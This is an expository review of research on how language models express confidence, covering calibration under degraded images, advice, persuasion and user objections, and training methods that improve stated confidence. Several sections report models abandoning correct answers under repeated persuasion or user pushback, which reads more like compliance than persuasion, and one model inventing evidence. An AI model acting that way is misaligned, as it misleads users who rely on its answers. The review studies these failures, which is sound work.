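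At 57%, the answer is still more likely right than wrong, so the model should keep it but report less confidence. A disruption can change the answer, the reported confidence or both, and if the answer changes, the new figure describes confidence in a different answer. When evidence is degraded, the model's confidence should fall to match the share of answers it still gets right. If a photograph is so dark that the model can only guess among four options, the model should report about 25% confidence.

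### Dark photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two models that accept images as well as text and have about two billion parameters each. Each model was shown 100 photographs of food and chose the dish in each from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, including compression, motion blur and underexposure, at three levels of severity.

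Most of the degradation did little harm to accuracy. Qwen2-VL got 99% right on the clean photographs and at least 87% on nearly all the degraded ones, but it got 22% right on severely underexposed photographs, which had 15% of the original brightness and added noise. On these, its stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%, and its token confidence (the mean probability of the answer's tokens) fell by 6 points.

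The title's claim that these models "know when they are wrong" rests on the AUROC of token confidence, which was 0.92 for Qwen2-VL on clean photographs, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence. But the model was 99% accurate on these photographs and made only one error, so the 0.92 reflects only how that one answer's confidence ranked against the rest. Strong glare is a better test, with 13 errors, and token confidence again had the higher AUROC (0.91 against 0.69). In severe low light, with 78 errors, stated confidence had the higher AUROC (0.68 against 0.62).

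Correcting Qwen2-VL's confidence based on clean photographs made its overconfidence in severe low light worse. On clean photographs, its confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%, so the correction raised its confidence. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the correction raised confidence from 87% to about 98%, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

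SmolVLM rarely gave a confidence figure. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 97% to 42% and its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.54. Neither SmolVLM nor Qwen2-VL could decline to answer. Ferdous cites an earlier study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus in which degraded images left the models overconfident, but models that refused more often were better calibrated. Those three models are obsolete, and SmolVLM and Qwen2-VL, both small, were never close to the leading models of their time. Qwen2-VL may also have stated about 90% confidence almost every time partly because the prompt included sample answers.

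### Missing information and partial knowledge

Evidence can also be missing from text. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are overconfident when clinical information is missing. Nazzal found that GPT-4.1 nano was less confident in its diagnoses when information was missing. These findings are compatible, because a model's confidence can fall and still be too high.

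A model can also lose part of its own ability. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of using a smaller model, degrading its memory, cutting its reasoning short, and quantization, which stores the model's parameters with less numerical precision. It reports narrow ranges in which ability drops substantially but confidence stays high. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, depending on where their ability came from. Models with partial or outdated memory were much more overconfident than models with complete ignorance, and more overconfident than models answering from supplied evidence.

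This pattern would make sense if a model's confidence increased with the familiarity of the question. A model that retains part of a fact would find the question familiar and could produce a plausible answer, while a model that retains none of it could do neither. If that is the explanation, a developer can't predict a weakened model's overconfidence from its accuracy alone. These results concern only calibration, though, and a model in one of the overconfident ranges might still give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

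### Advice from another model

When an adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives exactly how much its advice should change a model's confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to test several models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second prompt, the researchers told it that another model had also answered, and gave that model's accuracy on these questions (from 50% to 100%). They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no visible answer. They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer.

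If the model has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

If a model is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and an independent adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should still be 63% sure. Its confidence should fall below 50%, and it should switch answers, only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

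The researchers used token confidence, rescaled to match the model's accuracy, and never asked the model to state its confidence as a number. The table shows how many points Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When the first answer was hidden, disagreement moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreement moved it 1.095 times as far. When an adviser with 60% accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 92%, although it should have switched only if that confidence was below 60%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

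Kumaran and colleagues describe this as hypersensitivity to contradiction. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma had no indication that the advice contradicted it, and it may instead give too much weight to any advice, including advice that agrees with it. Some of the asymmetry would then arise because confidence can't rise above 100%. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and counts the opinion of a 70%-accurate adviser twice. Agreement would raise its confidence to 96% instead of 90%, and disagreement would lower it to 42% instead of 63%. The increase is 1.5 times as large as it should be and the decrease 2.2 times, although the model made the same mistake in both cases.

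Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, even when the adviser gave no answer. Gemma changed its answer in only 39% of disagreements when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. This reluctance to change disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, which is consistent with a bias towards its own answers. After subtracting the boost from seeing its own answer, the researchers found that disagreement still moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have.

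In an ordinary chat the model can see what it said before, so the right-hand column is closer to normal use. The final error of 9 points after disagreement is what remains after two much larger errors partly cancel, so a different prompt could easily change it. Answers and confidence almost inevitably changed together in this experiment, because the probabilities used to measure token confidence also determine the answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers they could see. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

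### Sustained persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, put models under more pressure, using yes/no questions on general knowledge, medical research and whether a post was hateful. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, then sent six other models up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the model the question again in a separate prompt, and left this question and its answer out of the conversation.

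A model can't know in advance that a persuader is wrong, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable. Giving up a well-known fact is harder to justify. If a model is 95% sure of an answer, the odds are 19 to 1, so a message should change its mind only if such messages are more than 19 times as common when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Repeating a claim rarely meets that standard. Llama 3.2-3B nevertheless abandoned its answer on nearly every question, usually after the first message. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer on 84% of the general-knowledge questions but only 43% of the medical ones.

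Huang and colleagues then asked the models to give a confidence from 0 to 5 along with their answers. Repeatedly expressing an attitude tends to strengthen it in people, but asking the models for confidence lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on the hateful posts fell from 61% to 5% in the basic version of the test. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 1 percentage point in the basic version, but by 49 when the system prompt also gave it a tendency to confirmation bias. Resistance rose, however, for Llama 3.2-3B on all three question sets and for Mistral 7B on two of them.

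Asking for a confidence rating thus changed the answers themselves. It is unclear whether confidence played any part in this. One possible explanation the researchers suggest is that producing a score is an extra task that interferes with holding a position, which could be tested by asking for an unrelated number instead. The resistance score is also flawed because it counts questions the model got wrong from the start as resisted. It is calculated as 100% minus the share of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong, so a prompt that lowers a model's initial accuracy would appear to make the model more resistant.

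Lower initial confidence ratings predicted that a model would change its answer, and the ratings fell from message to message before it did. They stayed high for answers that the model kept through all the messages. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer. These results don't show that the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, because the analysis concerns answers that were right to begin with.

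Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial prompts can also seriously distort a model's stated confidence and often change its answer.

Models that debate each other make the opposite error and become too confident. Liu and colleagues describe work by Prasad and Nguyen in which leading models were overconfident when they entered debates and grew more certain during them. Both sides could end up highly confident of winning, although their chances can't add up to more than 100%. Facing a competent opponent should not, on average, make a model more confident, so growing certainty on both sides clearly breaches the standard.

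### Revising alone and in company

A model that changes its mind after seeing other models' answers might have done the same after a second look on its own. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by having the model revise in two stages. The model first analyses a case, such as a difficult diagnosis or a faulty computer system, and gives its confidence in five claims. It then reviews its analysis privately, using three questions, such as what the strongest argument is against the claim it is most confident in. Finally, it sees the analyses of eight other models, with a summary of which way the majority leans on each claim, and revises again.

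In a check on five models, a plain request to review the analysis led them to revise 37% of their claims, while the three questions in the private step led them to revise 96%. Searching for counter-arguments can turn up real reasons to change, but a model that revises almost everything may only be doing what the questions seem to ask for. Without the private step, much of this revision would look like the influence of the other models.

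How much a model should defer to several advisers depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a yes/no claim and eight advisers, each with 60% accuracy, all disagree. If their errors are independent, the model's confidence should fall to about 14%. If they always make the same mistakes, they count as one adviser, and confidence should fall only to 73%. Language models make many of the same mistakes, so the right figure is probably closer to 73%, and a model does better to weigh the advisers' arguments than to count how many disagree.

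Abtahi and colleagues gave 11 of these models 30 cases with known answers. They inverted the figures for how strongly the majority supported each claim but left the arguments unchanged. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Mistral Small 3.1's score rose by 11.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 7.3, which suggests that these two models relied on the figures. The researchers call this capitulation, which is odd if a higher score means better revision.

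The benchmark covers 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its models are much more current than those in the other studies of disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 62.2 points, while GPT-5.4 was thirteenth with 58.7. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at controlling their own. Their results for OpenAI's models don't support this conclusion, because both scores rose from GPT-4.1 Nano through two larger versions to GPT-5.4, evaluation from 46 to 68 and control from 62 to 82.

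The scores are also weak evidence of accuracy. Of the 130 cases, 100 have no single correct answer, and part of the score on those cases depends on how closely the model's confidence in a claim matches the share of 28 other models that support it. A model with better judgement than the majority would lose points for disagreeing with it. The total score also combines changes in confidence with the quality of the written reasoning, so it can't show whether the other models' opinions changed a model's conclusion or only its confidence in that conclusion.

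### Measures that move in opposite directions

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports changes in answers and in confidence separately, and compares several measures of confidence on the same conversations. In each conversation, a model answers a short factual question and the user sends one of a few fixed replies. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, 119 of which it first answered correctly. The last two columns give the average change in points.

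| User's reply | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost | Stated confidence | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks it to answer again | 0 | 5 | −10 | +14 |
| "Yes, that's correct" | 2 | 8 | −10 | +14 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −17 | +2 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | −15 | +9 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 | −16 | – |

Stated confidence fell as much when the user agreed as when the user merely asked again. It also fell after every kind of objection, which breaks the rule that if some possible replies lower confidence, others must raise it. Token confidence rose, probably because the first answer was now part of the conversation, which makes the same words more probable the second time. Tran likewise treats token confidence as a measure of how fluently the model repeats itself.

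P(True) behaved differently again. On average it hardly changed except when the user objected and supplied a wrong answer, in which case it fell by 26 points. Where the model gave up a right answer, it fell by 85 points. The model had adopted the user's answer but, by this measure, still gave it a low probability of being true, so the change looks more like compliance than persuasion.

The objection with a wrong answer also changed how well two of the measures separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of token confidence fell from 0.852 to 0.630 and that of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, while that of P(True) stayed at about 0.86. The ECE of stated confidence improved from 0.497 to 0.375, but average stated confidence was still about 30 points below accuracy.

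Tran concludes that these measures can't all be estimates of one underlying belief, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Two measures of the same belief can diverge if each has its own bias, and token confidence is plainly biased if repetition alone can raise it. It is safer to conclude only that a result for one measure in a conversation doesn't carry over to another.

Among the models with usable figures, only Qwen2.5-7B stated lower confidence after all of the first four replies, and it did so on all six question sets. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed, and Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after all four replies. Qwen2.5-7B's starting confidence was also strangely low, averaging 28%, while Miao and Ungar recorded about 88% for the same model on other questions. The result may therefore depend on how Tran asked.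 In a weaker pattern, token confidence rose when a question was repeated but stated confidence did not. This appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set, but in a later rerun Mistral's token confidence didn't rise.

In nearly every model, a user who named an answer could change the model's, whether or not the user also said that the model was wrong. Naming the right answer corrected 57 of Qwen2.5-7B's errors without an objection and 65 with one. Of the 81 errors that remained after a request to answer again, further requests corrected two by the fifth turn, and a fresh conversation corrected none. When the model could abstain if it wasn't confident, it did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the correct answers it had kept. Treating abstention as a two-level confidence rating gives an AUROC of about 0.66. Tran tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, none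 of which is close to the current leaders.

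## What training and other ways of asking can repair

If a model has information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out, a small change in the questioning or the training should be enough to make it report that information. Trying to improve self-reports therefore also gives evidence about why they are poor. A new way of asking gives clearer evidence than training, because it doesn't teach the model anything about its past errors. Training can teach the model about those errors, just as marked answers can teach a probe which subjects a model is bad at. Better reports after training therefore don't prove that the model already had the information.

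### Rescaling the numbers

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and converts its confidence to better values. One common method is temperature scaling. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as learning one positive number T that rescales a model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, to improve calibration on held-out questions. For a single confidence c, the equivalent is to divide the log-odds by T:

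ln[f(c) / (1 − f(c))] = (1/T) × ln[c / (1 − c)].

With T = 3, 95% becomes 73%, 90% becomes 68% and 80% becomes 61%. This can greatly reduce an overconfident model's ECE, but it can't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. The function f is strictly increasing, so it preserves that order, including any ties. Successful rescaling is therefore no evidence that the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

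Recalibration is guaranteed to preserve the order of a model's confidence scores only when it applies the same strictly increasing function to every answer. Separate functions for law and maths can reorder answers from the two subjects. Temperature scaling over several answer options can also change the order, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Suppose a model gives three options 50%, 49% and 1% on one question, and 48%, 26% and 26% on another. At a temperature of 0.5, its confidence in the top options becomes 51% and 63%, which reverses their order.

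### Comparing two questions

A model that says "90%" about half of all questions may still be able to say which of two answers it trusts more. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed models two questions with their own answers and asked which one they were more confident of having answered correctly. They matched each question with up to 15 others and turned the preferences into scores, much as chess federations turn results into ratings. One of their methods, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each question a positive score s and assumes that

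P(model prefers question i to question j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

It then finds the scores that best fit the observed preferences.

The researchers tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Like Tian and colleagues, they measured the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered. The table shows the gains, in points, over a single stated confidence and over a method that combines 15 sampled answers and confidences.

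| Model | Gain over one stated confidence | Gain over 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The gains in the first column come from better discrimination, not higher accuracy, because the methods were compared on the same answers as the single stated confidence. They are also larger than they look, because this area has a narrow range. A model with 80% accuracy gets about 0.80 if its confidence is random, and only 0.8 × (1 − ln 0.8), or 0.98, if its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. But some of the improvement probably comes from asking 15 times instead of once, since the average gain is 3.5 points over the single stated confidence and 1.7 over the method that also uses 15 replies.

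This is good evidence that the models had information, some of it about their answers, that their stated confidence didn't reflect. When GPT-4o had to say which question was harder for it, without seeing its answers, the area fell from 0.872 to 0.819, below the 0.840 for ordinary stated confidence. But each comparison was between two different questions, so a sense of their difficulty could account for much of the result. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing lowered the area slightly, to 0.868, partly because it sometimes invented evidence for both answers.

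The method doesn't repair calibration. Its scores rank the questions in one batch, and turning them into probabilities would require marked answers.

### Asking about effort and ability

Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept to one question at a time but asked about more than confidence. After each task, 12 models rated their effort, understanding and ability, how pleasant the task was, their self-esteem and the task's relevance to their goals. They rated their confidence last, and all ratings ran from 1 to 10. The 38 tasks covered eight domains, including coding, maths and science.

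The best single rating usually had a higher AUROC than confidence. For proprietary models, the average gain was 10.1 points on standard tasks and 6.7 on hard ones; for open models, it was 8.4 and 8.9. Effort and ability were most often the best predictors, while pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals added little. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, and ability and confidence worked best on recall tasks.

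Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results overstates how well the method works. With roughly 3,200 answers per model at each level of difficulty, chance would produce only a small part of these gains, but a user would still have to choose a rating in advance. Averaging all seven avoids this choice, but it lowered the AUROC by 7 to 12 points compared with confidence alone. A program that learned from marked answers how to combine the ratings raised it by 5 to 17 points.

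Asking for effort ratings instead of confidence also improved calibration, because the effort ratings were less optimistic across model sizes. However, an effort rating of 3 out of 10 does not naturally translate into a probability of success.

The models rated their effort with the finished response in their context, so they may have given longer responses higher ratings. Moran and Whiting found that longer explanations predicted failure, so effort ratings based on length could predict errors without any judgement of whether the answer was right. Comparing the AUROC of the effort ratings with that of response length would show how much the ratings add.

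### Training a model to state its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each training question and calculated the share that agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give the most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence. After training, the model can state its confidence in a single reply.

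The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three question sets together. The last three sets were not part of the training.

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
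| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved on the training subjects, and accuracy hardly changed. The gains were smaller on new subjects. The rise in AUROC on LegalBench wasn't statistically significant, and on TruthfulQA the AUROC rose but the ECE got worse. The maths result may not apply to normal use. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if its accuracy is 25% or less, so GPT-4.1-mini presumably answered these problems without working through them.

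Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This didn't make GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the new subjects, where the AUROC was 0.63, 0.69 and 0.58. Training on single answers didn't help the model pick the question on which its sampled answers agreed more, either. They conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines rather than drawing on one underlying signal.

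The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. After training on single answers, GPT-4.1-mini picked the medical question it had answered correctly in 74% of the pairs with only one right answer, up from 66%. Even if training on one task didn't improve the other at all, the model could still be using a single signal for both, but have to learn separately how to turn it into a number and into a choice. Training on both tasks raised GPT-4.1-mini's pooled AUROC on the new subjects from 0.73 to 0.76, and Llama's from 0.70 to 0.74.

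These tests don't reveal one limitation of the confidence labels. Each label belongs to a question and is paired with the model's most common answer to it. The training doesn't reward the model for being more confident in a right answer than in a wrong answer to the same question. The model may therefore have become better at judging which questions it can answer without learning to check its answers.

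### The failure and rescue of Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli tried similar training on Gemma 3 4B, the small model whose probes had far outperformed its stated confidence. He registered the design and success criterion before collecting data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right.

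The training failed. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could match most of its training targets by always giving 95% as its confidence.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, a change he had not registered in advance, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so learning the format of the reply can't explain the gain. But the trained model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It gave 95% to half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% to the other half, of which 22% were right, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was again about 50%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence in them.

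Cacioli describes the result as compressing a ten-sample signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single reply, but that signal counts how many of the ten samples were right, which requires the answer key. Agreement among the samples would be less informative, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. The probes are a fairer comparison, and the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the untrained model. The AUROC of 0.774 after training is therefore consistent with the idea that training gave the model a way to report information it already had.

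The gain carried over only weakly to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Measured accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which is surprising after training on trivia. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli used a different program to read them, so differences in scoring may account for part of both increases. He regards the whole experiment as exploratory because he changed the design after seeing the first result. It also used only one small model and one training run.

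### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to report its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for the squared error of the stated confidence q. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

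p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when it is above, so the model's average reward is highest when it reports q = p. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. With q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

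The reward for a right answer is needed because, with the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some proper scoring rules would encourage this even with the reward. Under a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the absurd answer would score 0.

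The squared penalty also rewards discrimination, because the average of p² over many questions equals the square of the model's accuracy plus the variance of p. A model that always reported its average accuracy would receive only the first term.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions but left both in the test questions. The table compares the results with those of the untrained model and a model rewarded only for right answers.

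| Model | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, six new sets | ECE, six new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA, where the two trained models scored 62.1% and 63.0%. The gain in discrimination carried over to the new questions better than the gain in calibration did.

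Most of the improvement in the Brier score on HotpotQA came from calibration. The score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with 62.1% accuracy could have reached about 0.235 by reporting 62.1% confidence for every answer. By Murphy's formula, resolution contributed only about 0.03. The token confidence of the model rewarded only for right answers also contained useful information that was missing from its stated confidence. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence after training with the penalty.

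Changing the reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. Asking the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 without any such analysis.

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on maths problems, and the AUROC on maths reached 0.67. A brief warm-up on written analyses of uncertainty raised it to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8% with the warm-up and 50.9% without it.

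### Rewarding agreement with the model's own samples

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly rewarded faithful calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia could meet this standard by claiming 100% confidence, even though the capital is Canberra.

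Their models attached a confidence to each sentence of a reply. Let F be the share of sentences whose confidence is close to the consistency found by sampling. The model also had to predict this share, and its prediction F̂ determined a score:

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)².

During training, the model wrote several replies to each question and learned from how each reply's reward compared with the group's average. If a reply was more faithful than average, the researchers multiplied the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, so that part counted for up to twice as much when the model had also judged the reply's faithfulness accurately.

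Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten question sets, including maths. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness was 0.54 before training, 0.51 after training without the multiplier and 0.83 after training with it. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84. The improvement therefore carried over well to new tasks. However, the multiplier is never below 1, so some of the improvement may have come from giving faithful replies more weight, regardless of how accurately the model had judged them.

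These results don't establish that stated confidence became better at identifying errors. The main results include no AUROC, and their Brier scores compare correctness with sampling consistency, not with stated confidence. The multiplier had mixed effects even on those scores, worsening Llama's from 0.20 to 0.26 and improving Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.19.

### What later fine-tuning does

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how this affects confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement among samples. It did not test stated confidence. The paper covered three tasks, six models and 12 scores, which gave 216 combinations. Fine-tuning made the scores worse in 112 combinations (43 of the changes were statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 were significant).

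The paper calls this a change in calibration, but it measures discrimination, by discarding outputs in order of confidence and comparing the quality of the rest with what a perfect order and a random order would give. Some of the large changes may have occurred because the models did not yet produce suitable outputs for the tasks before fine-tuning. When the comparison started after the first pass through the training data, the scores still got worse in 110 cases, but only two of these changes were significant.

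*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them significantly miscalibrated in low-resource languages, those with little available text, even when the training data contained none of those languages. Developers therefore need to remeasure a model's calibration or AUROC after further training.

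### Whether the repairs survive disruption

There appears to be no published test of whether the gains from pairwise comparison or from any of these forms of confidence training survive a reworded request, degraded evidence or a user's objection. The gap is serious for the trained models, which may have learned to respond to one particular prompt. Xia and colleagues found that rewording the request for confidence shifted the figures even in models without such training.

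Some studies made narrower checks of how stable the judgements were. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that the models' ratings stayed the same when the models used words instead of numbers or rated one quality at a time. Steyvers and colleagues checked whether the order of the two questions mattered. GPT-4.1-mini chose the first one 55% of the time before training and 54% after. Damani and colleagues had their trained model analyse the same answer several times, and its confidence usually varied little. But on new tasks, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers still added up to more than 100%.

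*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) provides the closest test of whether a trained skill still works when the prompt is reworded. The researchers trained 12 models to draw random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt, then added an irrelevant sentence about the weather or rewrote the description in a data format. Every model did better with its worst version of the prompt after training than with its best version before training. Training can therefore produce a skill that doesn't depend on one wording, but these models didn't have to judge whether an answer was right.
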